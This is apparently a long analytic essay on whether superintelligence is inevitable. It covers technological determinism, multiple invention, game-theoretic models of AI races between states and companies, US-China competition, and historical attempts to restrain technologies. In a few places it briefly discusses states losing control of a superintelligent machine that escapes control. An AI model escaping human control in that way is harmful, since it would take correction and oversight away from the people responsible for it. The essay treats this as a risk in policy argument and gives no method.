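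The main evidence offered for a fixed order is that independent inventors often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and extracted the metal with an electric current. Neither knew of the other, and smelters still use their process. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in England reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. The dispute that followed cost millions of dollars before Bell's side won in 1879, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025), which adds that Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented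 light bulbs in 1880. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded that multiple discovery is "in principle the dominant pattern" in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation.

Barnett and colleagues find the same pattern in AI. They infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

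The essay also cites civilisations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids around central plazas, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Similarly, octopuses and their relatives evolved an eye with a lens, iris and retina independently of vertebrates. The essay concludes that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies facing the problem will find it.

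### Heilbroner's more careful version

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) separated two claims often grouped as technological determinism. The first is that technology develops in a fixed sequence. The second is that technology determines what kind of society people live in, as in Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. A person can accept either claim without the other, and the argument that AI is bound to come depends mainly on the first.

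Heilbroner believed that inventions arrive in a fixed order. As evidence, he cited simultaneous invention, the absence of great leaps (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700), and scientists' ability to predict in general terms what technology will do in twenty-five or even fifty years. He explained the order by arguing that inventors are limited by what people know and by what industry can make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven machine in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to such a cylinder. This explanation is better evidence for a tech tree than any list of simultaneous inventions, because it shows what prevents an invention from arriving earlier.

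But Heilbroner claimed the sequence only for societies "interested in originating and applying" such technology, and he thought that social rewards partly determine where technology advances. For example, French and then English manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts, but the system didn't catch on in either country because it got little support from the government or the market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner concluded that determinism was a problem of a particular historical period, when technical change had been unleashed but the means of controlling it were "still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until there was far more public control over technology. He therefore attributed the lack of control to the institutions of 1967, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat it as a permanent fact about humanity.

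Other writers also looked for the cause in human habits. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, argued in the 1950s that once people judge every method by its efficiency, they adopt the most efficient one automatically, and nobody directs the overall process. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, described in the 1970s how people adjust their goals to suit the tools they already have. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a weaker form of determinism, in which technology and society influence each other but technical momentum has the greater effect.

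The political scientist Allan Dafoe, whose 2015 typology Jedlička cites, argued that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. Determinism looks obviously true over three centuries, in which nearly every country that could get electricity got it. But what happens in one industry over ten years depends heavily on who funds what. Forecasts of superintelligence by 2030 concern this shorter scale, where determinism is weakest.

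### How common multiple discovery is

Scholars have compiled long lists of multiple discoveries. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* mentions 150 cases that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented in 1922 and 261 that Merton had found by 1961. Merton also noticed that scholars had kept rediscovering the phenomenon of multiple discovery since the early nineteenth century.

But Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that multiple discovery is possible, because nobody compiled them from a survey of all ideas. Clancy gathered several attempts to measure the rate. Potter reports the tentative result as about 2–3% for simultaneous discoveries in science, and perhaps an 8% chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within the next decade. These rates seem too low for multiple discovery to be the dominant pattern.

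Determinists can fairly reply, as Merton himself did, that publication prevents duplicates. Once newspapers have described the telephone, nobody spends five years inventing it, so the count omits everyone who would have invented it a little later. Several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery but not for a technological invention, as INSEAD Knowledge observes, so a runner-up inventor may leave little record. The same article notes that some pairs of "twin" papers are more alike than others, so any count also depends on how similar two discoveries must be to qualify as the same. The share of inventions that somebody else would soon have made is therefore probably well above 3%, but nobody knows how far above. Such redundancy is easy to believe in the case of AI, where several companies train similar models by similar methods.

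### Losing one inventor and stopping them all

Even if every invention had a dozen would-be inventors, this would not show that people cannot stop an invention. Suppose twenty teams work independently on the same device and each has a 10% chance of success in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and the chance that two or more succeed is 61%. If one team disbands after its leader dies, the chance of at least one success falls only to 86%. But if a law, a loss of funding or a shared fear of the device cuts every team's chance to 1%, the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 18%. If all twenty teams stop, it falls to zero.

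We should expect frequent multiples in the first case, and they show that the device doesn't depend on any one person. But we can learn almost nothing from them about a decision that reaches all the teams at once, because few of the inventors on these lists faced one. Bell and Gray, for example, both wanted the telephone patent, and nobody was asking either of them to stop.

A determinist can answer that a joint decision to stop works only if nearly every team joins it. If nineteen teams stop and one carries on, that team still has a 65% chance of success within ten years. This is true, but the argument then depends on how many teams could hold out and what each would need, rather than on the history of invention. Inventing the telephone took a workshop and a few assistants. Frontier AI is concentrated, as Borretti describes, which makes holdouts rarer and easier to find, at least for now.

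Another weakness of the lists is that they include only inventions that people made. Suppose ten inventions become possible in the same year, and people make five of them within two years but never make the others. A historian who measures the delay for every known invention will find none longer than two years, and may conclude that invention follows quickly once the conditions are right. The GPT-4 example has this problem, since it is part of the argument only because OpenAI trained the model. Treating the supply of chips as an outside condition is also odd, because companies chose to buy the chips.

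Determinists can fairly ask for examples of the missing inventions. Critics usually offer human cloning, but Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone much of an advantage. They say the real test is a technology with large, immediate benefits and no good substitute.

### A tree has many orders

The tech tree also fixes less of the order of invention than the essay claims. If each invention needs certain earlier ones, the inventions form a partial order, in which lenses must come before telescopes but telescopes can come before or after clocks. Two chains of ten inventions each, with a strict order inside each chain and no links between them, can be merged into one history in 184,756 ways.

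Drago makes the point with weapons in *Technocalvinism*: "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individual users as an alternative to replacing them, so he too has a commercial interest in the answer. He argues for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. This is possible wherever the protective technology does not depend on the dangerous one. AI is a mixed case because researchers can develop some safety methods on today's models but may need more capable models to test others.

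Barnett and colleagues would probably reply that incentives determine which of the orders permitted by the tree occurs, so companies will always take the most profitable branch first. This is often right, but governments constantly change what is profitable through subsidies, taxes and liability. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on price.

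He also disputes the historical evidence. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

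People usually explain the wheel example by saying that a cart is not much use without oxen or horses. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows and that the Incas had llamas. Neither side can prove its case about carts, but the comparison with Spain counts against a single line of progress. According to an account he quotes, the Maya calendar was more accurate than the European one, which would put the Maya ahead in astronomy even though they were behind in transport.

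Drago's more serious objection is that nobody could prove the theory wrong. If a technology is missing, a determinist can say that it wasn't important enough or that its time has not come. He notes that the essay he is criticizing starts with technologies that emerge "almost spontaneously" and later narrows its claim to those that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago took the title of his own essay from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He thinks people find a technological version of the doctrine attractive because it relieves them of blame for what they build.

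Narrowing the claim is legitimate, though, and the narrower version could be tested by ranking technologies by expected advantage in advance and then seeing which ones people gave up. Advanced AI would rank near the top, so it would remain the determinists' strongest example. But the narrower claim is about how people respond to large rewards, and it no longer depends much on inventions arriving in a fixed order.

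Drago also uses AI as evidence that people can change the timing of inventions. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, when it might have made more money by keeping it secret. Wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks these choices brought general AI forward by decades. Determinists answer that rivals would have made the same discoveries a few years later, and Drago's estimate does seem high. But even a shift of a few years is enough to refute a claim that superintelligence is bound to arrive by a certain date in the next decade.

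### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a form of determinism that avoids most of these objections. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that unless scientific and technological development "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't specify when or in what order this will happen. He allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or there might instead be only a slow trickle of inventions. He also notes that people may not use a capability they have.

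Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would reach it. Or people might never develop a capability that they could develop, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an exception of the second kind. The conjecture therefore cannot prove that such a ban would fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that it would.

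He does give a reason to expect failure. Progress in neighbouring fields can make a neglected technology so easy that even a tiny effort is enough to develop it. If a forbidden project costs $10 billion today and general progress halves the cost every two years, it will cost about $10 million after twenty years and less than $10,000 after forty. Inspectors can watch for $10 billion projects much more easily than for $10,000 ones. The yearly chance that such a ban fails therefore starts very low but rises over time, whereas permanent success requires that chance to keep falling.

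This is the determinists' best argument, and it applies to AI, where both chips and algorithms keep improving. It suggests that a lasting halt would have to slow those improvements too, or else use the time gained to make the technology safe. It does not suggest that a halt would be pointless, since twenty years is a long time in AI and the conjecture is compatible with a first superintelligence in 2030 or in 2130.

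### Different routes to the same place

In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Keller also takes the determinist view that technology shapes society, and gives examples from farming. Rice needs irrigation that many households must fund and coordinate, while wheat suits family farms. Cultures that farmed with ploughs valued physical strength more than those that used hoes, and became more patriarchal. This makes Keller worry about AI, because governments that no longer need their citizens' work may not treat them well.

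But an inevitable outcome can come about in different ways. Keller argues that Britain was going to lose its empire because it was too small to run one for ever. America left quickly, Canada and Australia gradually, and India in a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. How independence happened mattered at least as much to the people living through it as the fact that it happened.

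Barnett and colleagues answer that if full automation will bring medical cures, delaying it means people will die waiting for them. Keller accepts part of this and expects campaigns against self-driving cars to kill people by delaying a safer technology. But the answer depends on full automation turning out well, which their essay discusses in only a few sentences. If it turned out badly, Borretti's comparison with death would apply, and full automation would be worth postponing even if it were inevitable.

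According to Jedlička, societies take different routes because people interpret a technology, organise for or against it, and make early choices that later become hard to reverse. In Britain, Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge displace more than twenty others. Jedlička's argument is aimed at scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI without much resistance, such as the one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, but it also applies to Mechanize. Jedlička adds that fear of an approaching singularity could cause a political upheaval that redirects or prevents it, and calls this a "social singularity". Here "singularity" means a break in politics, which requires no superhuman machine.

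A determinist can point out that both countries got railways. The gauge example shows that politics can choose between variants of a technology, but not that it can prevent the technology altogether. Jedlička also concedes that the timing of such upheavals is hard to predict, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. If AI develops as fast as some forecasters expect, the reaction may come too late to change much.

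A further objection is that the essay takes humanity's present lack of coordination for granted. Treaties, regulators and inspection systems are inventions too, and a civilisation that became better at acting together could choose which technologies to develop. Heilbroner similarly hoped for greater public control. Determinists can reply that building such a civilisation might take a century, while today's institutions will make the decisions about AI. They can also cite Dafoe, who traced the apparent autonomy of technology to military and economic competition, in which a society that gives up a large advantage loses ground to one that takes it. On that account, inventions keep coming because rivals are afraid to stop, so the case for inevitability weakens if the rivalry does.

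## Competition between companies and states

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge argued that competition makes the singularity impossible to prevent. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, progress would continue. All advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages, he argued, that forbidding them by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favour the dangerous version.

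This argument makes two assumptions, either of which could be false: that whoever builds the machine gets the advantage, and that restraint by one side would not make restraint by the other more likely.

### How rivalry selects technologies

Dafoe supplied the mechanism that Vinge left out, which is competition. He explained it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, while he was running frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Critics of determinism say that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". When one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, its neighbours either copy the group or gradually lose their resources to it. After a few generations, nearly everyone left is using the technology, including people who never wanted it. Conquest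 is rare because people see the pressure coming and adapt in advance.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, which protected a society with samurai at the top. Japan fell far behind in firearms, though Dafoe goes too far in saying it lost the technology altogether, since it still had old-fashioned matchlocks in the nineteenth century. This lasted for about 200 years, until Commodore Perry arrived from America in 1853 with steamships and cannon. He gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

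Japan shows that one society can't opt out for ever while others press ahead, though it held out for two centuries, helped by the sea. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if all the leading powers held back, because nobody in Europe or America was doing so. Guns also gave power to the people who owned them, whereas a society that built a superintelligent machine and lost control of it would gain no competitive advantage. Dafoe's scheme allows for this, because above military and economic selection he placed selection by the environment, which can eliminate a society that has beaten all its rivals.

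### A race between two players

Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one builds, the builder gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1. Building gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, 4 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. Both sides therefore build and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it captures Vinge's argument well. If its rival builds, a country that bans superintelligence on its own only lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.

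Now suppose that building carries a probability *d* of a disaster that leaves both sides with −10, whoever caused it. If the rival holds, a builder can expect (1 − *d*) × 4 − 10*d*, or 4 − 14*d*. That exceeds the 3 from holding only if *d* is below 1/14, or about 7%. If the rival builds, the disaster may happen anyway. Building then gives 1 − 11*d* and holding gives −10*d*, so building is still better, by 1 − *d*.

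When *d* is above 7%, the game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold and one where both build. In either, neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Which one happens depends on trust. With *d* at 10%, a side should hold only if it is at least 69% sure that its rival will hold too. At 20%, it needs to be only 31% sure. But if it scores losing the race at −8 instead of 0, making it almost as bad as the disaster, the 31% rises to 80%. People who see defeat by China (or by America) this way can accept a high estimate of the danger and still want to race.

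So far the danger has been the same with one builder or two. If each builder adds a separate risk, the race is harder to sustain. At 10% each, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. Building against a builder then gives 1 − 11 × 0.19, or −1.09, slightly worse than the −1 from holding. On these payoffs, the race stops being stable once each builder's risk, *d*, passes about 9%, because each side should then hold even if it expects the other to build.

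| Chance of disaster per builder | Building against a rival who holds (holding gives 3) | Stable outcomes if a second builder adds no risk | Stable outcomes if each builder adds its own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.72 | both build | both build |
| 8% | 2.88 | both hold, or both build | both hold, or both build |
| 20% | 1.20 | both hold, or both build | both hold |

It is hard to say which of the last two columns is closer to the truth. A second laboratory adds little risk if it uses the same training method as the first and that method has a fatal flaw, but it may more than double the risk if competition makes both laboratories skimp on testing.

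The percentages depend on payoffs chosen for illustration, but the pattern explains much of the disagreement about inevitability. Someone who puts *d* at 2% will see a prisoner's dilemma, expect a race whatever anyone says, and think calls for restraint are naive. Someone who puts it at 20% will see a trust problem that diplomacy might solve. They can disagree about whether superintelligence is inevitable even if they agree about human nature, economics and the military value of AI.

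Whether the players hold back depends on how dangerous they believe building is, and the less worried player's belief matters more. If one side puts the danger at 2% and the other at 20%, the first will build regardless, so restraint requires both to be afraid. Vinge said that fear would make no difference even if both were afraid. His conclusion holds only if the frightened governments also expect one another to build, and if a second builder adds little risk.

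### More detailed models

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern in a much richer model. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate slower than full speed. Whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which each company responds only to the current state of the race. When the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing" (keeping roughly level with safety) are equilibria. At high risk, only pacing is.

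Suppose that racing together would make both companies' profits grow by 20% a year, that safety advances half as fast as AI could, and that the risk is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety. Pacing then cuts each company's annual profit growth by about ten percentage points, so both do better by pacing if the risk of disaster is above about 10% a year. The model assumes that the companies care only about their own lost profits, so any concern for everybody else would make pacing easier.

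*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result. In its model, the point at which a player deploys AI stays the same however severe the disaster would be. In a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, because a side that waits can expect to survive. In this model of the AI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe. The same is true of the two-player game if the rival builds. Building is still better by 1 − *d* when −10 is replaced with −1,000, because the player suffers the same loss from the disaster either way. The size of the disaster matters only if a player's restraint makes it less likely, so the paper's bleak conclusion depends on its assumption that restraint does not.

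Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad losing control would have to be before states preferred to pause. In their model, a state that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins it has a 15% chance of losing control of its machine. They score a safe victory as 1 and, in the harshest version, a safe defeat as 0. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, a mutual pause is stable by their formulas if both think losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. For a state to pause while its rival raced, it would have to think losing control about 8.9 times as bad. If the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible, the two figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. A large lead makes the leader readier to pause,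 but the follower may see the pause as its chance to overtake.

A state that pauses in this model can still win, so "pausing" is closer to building slowly and safely than to giving up superintelligence. The model therefore has little bearing on a lasting ban. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

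Their argument that a pause is becoming more likely depends on governments taking the danger more seriously. As evidence, they cite open letters, American polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summits of 2023 and 2024. Most of this predates the present American administration, which talks about AI differently. They also cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. If governments are as divided as the researchers, some will see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma and others as a problem of trust.

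### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American leaders talk as if there were a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, and President Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The attitude is older than his administration. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

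In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI race exposes the United States to three dangers. First, China might win. Second, the race might cause a war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the balance of power, and either could hand nuclear decisions to machines to act faster. Third, both countries might lose control of what they build, because a race takes time and money away from safety research and discourages them from working on it together.

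Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a dilemma for anyone who plans to win the race to superintelligence in secret. If spies can steal the work, the rival keeps up and the lead is worth little. If they can't, a nuclear-armed rival that expects superintelligence to end its independence has a reason to attack the data centres before the system is finished. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that the rival would attack, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over apparently harmless computing. They think an attack would be more likely if the AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

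Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has joined this race so far. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China neither talks nor acts in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race for lasting dominance. Even the American government has acted inconsistently, allowing Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, and that the real contest is over which armed forces can adopt it well. The small budget share is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because companies pay for most frontier research.

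There is also evidence on the other side. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this announcement when it argued that a moratorium by America alone would give China a huge advantage. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan in investment, and cites a Reuters report that China had told its leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The travel advice looks like an early version of the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues say is missing.

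Alibaba's roadmap is the strongest of these pieces of evidence because its stated goal is superintelligence, but it is only one company's plan. A government can spend heavily on AI for factories, surveillance and ordinary weapons without trying to build superintelligence. The lack of public signs proves little about secret intentions, although Katzke and Futerman think a project on this scale would be hard to hide from foreign intelligence agencies. The evidence shows strong competition in AI generally, but not yet a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first.

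The American argument that "we must build because they will" covers only the case where China builds. If China is holding, or merely undecided, the United States is choosing between a payoff of 3 for holding and 4 − 14*d* for building, so an American project makes sense only if the danger is small. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a project might also lead China to build.

### The race between companies

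According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the existing race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. Their leaders have often described it as a contest between countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both said that a more democratic world depended on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. Amodei had written of using AI to gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left America without an equal. OpenAI argued that even rules on copyrighted material would damage America's chances against China. Companies that want lighter regulation have a reason to make this argument whether or not it is true.

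By 2026 some of the leaders had become more open to slowing AI down. In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, a lecture printed in May, Clark (2026) said that if there were an elegant way to slow AI down and give humanity more time, doing so "would likely be a good thing". He added that without a coordinated global slowdown, companies and countries remain locked in a competition that drowns out questions about the survival of the species. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. But in August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

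The September statements don't prove that the laboratories are in a game of trust, in which they could stop if they were sure of one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player would also sincerely welcome a joint slowdown, because it yields a payoff of 3 instead of 1. The two games differ in what a laboratory would do if its rivals held back, and none has yet faced that choice. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

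Fudenberg and Koh also identify a practical obstacle to restraint. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so rivals see one another's progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the further ahead a company can get before anyone responds, and the more it gains by breaking a promise to go slowly. A company that suspects its rivals of doing this has less reason to keep its own promise. Restraint would be easier to sustain if companies were more open about their internal models. American companies also share a government that could require all of them to slow down together, which rival states do not.

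## What has stopped or slowed technologies, and what could slow AI

Governments and scientists have often tried to hold back technologies that other people wanted. Some of these restraints have lasted for decades, while others collapsed within a few years. This history gives some idea of the conditions under which restraint lasts, though it can't settle what will happen with AI.

### Six attempts at restraint

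| Technology | Who restrained it | Period | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | Britain, to keep it from foreign rivals | 1774–1843 for cotton machines | Rivals had it within a generation |
| Strong encryption | The United States, to keep it from foreigners and criminals | 1990s | Free software spread worldwide |
| Nuclear power | Regulators and voters in some countries | Since the 1970s | Stalled in the United States, continued elsewhere |
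| Nuclear weapons | Most states, by treaty | Since 1970 | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | Most states, by treaty | Since 1975 | Most states appear to comply, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Human cloning | Dozens of states and most scientists | Since 1997 | No confirmed birth |

Britain banned the export of textile machines and, until 1824, the emigration of the craftsmen who could build them. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice at a Derbyshire cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790, he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island.

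American controls on encryption failed for a similar reason. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let the authorities read users' messages. But Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years but never charged him. In both cases, one country tried to keep a technology from people who had not agreed to go without it and who could get it by memorizing it or downloading it.

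Nuclear weapons are much harder to copy. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and difficult to hide. Most countries have also promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire the weapons, and they accept inspections. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. The treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which announced that it was leaving.

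The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon but provides no inspectors. The United States had already ended its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. It could hide the programme partly because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory.

Restraint has been most successful with human cloning. Many countries banned it after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the remaining obstacles to cloning humans are probably not mainly technical.

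In *On Inevitability*, Borretti cites nuclear power as a valuable technology that society gave up out of excessive caution, and calls it "effectively illegal everywhere". This is an exaggeration, since France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and China is building new ones quickly. But American utilities did cancel about a hundred planned reactors from the 1970s onwards, as costs rose and rules tightened.

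### Does restraint need a substitute?

To explain such cases, Barnett and colleagues argue that people can easily restrain a technology when an alternative works about as well for nearly the same price, as coal and gas do in place of nuclear power. They say restraint can also last for a while when a technology's benefits come slowly, as with cloning. But they expect restraint to fail when the advantages are quick and overwhelming, as they think AI's will be.

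Biological weapons fit the rule fairly well. Germs act slowly and can spread back to the attacker, and when the United States gave up its biological weapons, it still had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies.

The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws on his colleague Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of nuclear power, human challenge trials and geoengineering.

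In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works. During the Covid pandemic, such trials might have given an answer sooner than ordinary ones, in which researchers must wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Although thousands of people were dying every day, regulators still relied on ordinary trials to approve the first vaccines.

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Cutting emissions is a much slower substitute. Opposition among scientists has still held back much of the research.

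These cases show that people sometimes give up large benefits for ethical reasons or out of fear of side effects. But Barnett and colleagues can still answer that neither technology would let one country overpower another. Because AI Impacts set out to find examples of restraint, we can't use its list to estimate how often restraint succeeds.

Nuclear weapons are the determinists' best example, but South Africa is an exception. It gave up its nuclear weapons even though they had no real substitute and no ally had promised to protect it with theirs. The determinists are still right about the world as a whole, since nine states keep nuclear weapons. The difference between restraint by some states and restraint by all matters more for superintelligence than for most technologies. Having nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five makes the world safer, but a single superintelligence that escaped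 control might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Missile defence may be the best counterexample. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide shields against each other's missiles. A working shield would have been an enormous advantage, but each side expected the other to respond by building more missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The counterexample is imperfect because the shields of the time barely worked.

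Very few technologies have worked, had no substitute and also promised quick dominance, and it is hard to find a clear case in which every capable power gave one up. The main such technology, the atomic bomb, came out of a secret wartime project that outsiders had no chance to oppose. One or two cases are enough to make worry about AI reasonable, but not to conclude, as Barnett and colleagues do, that "Little can stop" full automation.

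How easily a technology could be copied explains the six cases at least as well as whether it had a substitute. Controls failed when the technology could be carried in a mechanic's memory or a computer file, and did better when it needed a huge plant. Training a frontier AI model takes a vast, visible installation, much as enriching uranium does, but the finished model is a file of numbers, its "weights", which a thief can copy as easily as PGP. Restraint is therefore much more likely to work before training than after it.

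### The argument from concentration

Borretti thinks people can stop superintelligence, mainly because so few organisations can build it. He argues that the spread of nuclear weapons once looked far more inevitable than superintelligence does now. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb, and even North Korea managed to build one, but only the United States and China are in the AI race.

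The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that American laboratories use to train frontier models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chips go into data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. A government that wanted to limit AI could act on the developers, the data centres, the chips or the machines that make them.

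Some governments already use these points of control against rivals. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports three American bills on the subject: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Such controls could slow China, but they do not by themselves slow American companies.

The best reply to Borretti is that only the frontier of AI development is concentrated, and only for now. Laboratories keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Epoch AI estimated that the amount needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every eight months up to 2023. If that trend continues, training a model as good as one that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper, and about $240,000 in eight, which thousands of organisations could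 afford.

The leading AI developers also have competitors close behind them. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Some of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and further train them. Once a developer releases such a model, no government can recall every copy.

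Borretti could answer that followers depend on leaders. Much of the progress that makes training cheaper comes from experiments at the big laboratories, and Chinese companies have learned from the outputs of American models. If the leaders stopped, costs would probably fall more slowly and the followers would have less to copy. That seems right, but it would only delay the followers. Published methods will stay public, and somebody will keep improving them unless the limits also cover research.

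Concentration is therefore a much better argument against the singularity being inevitable within ten years than for a ban that would have to last a century.

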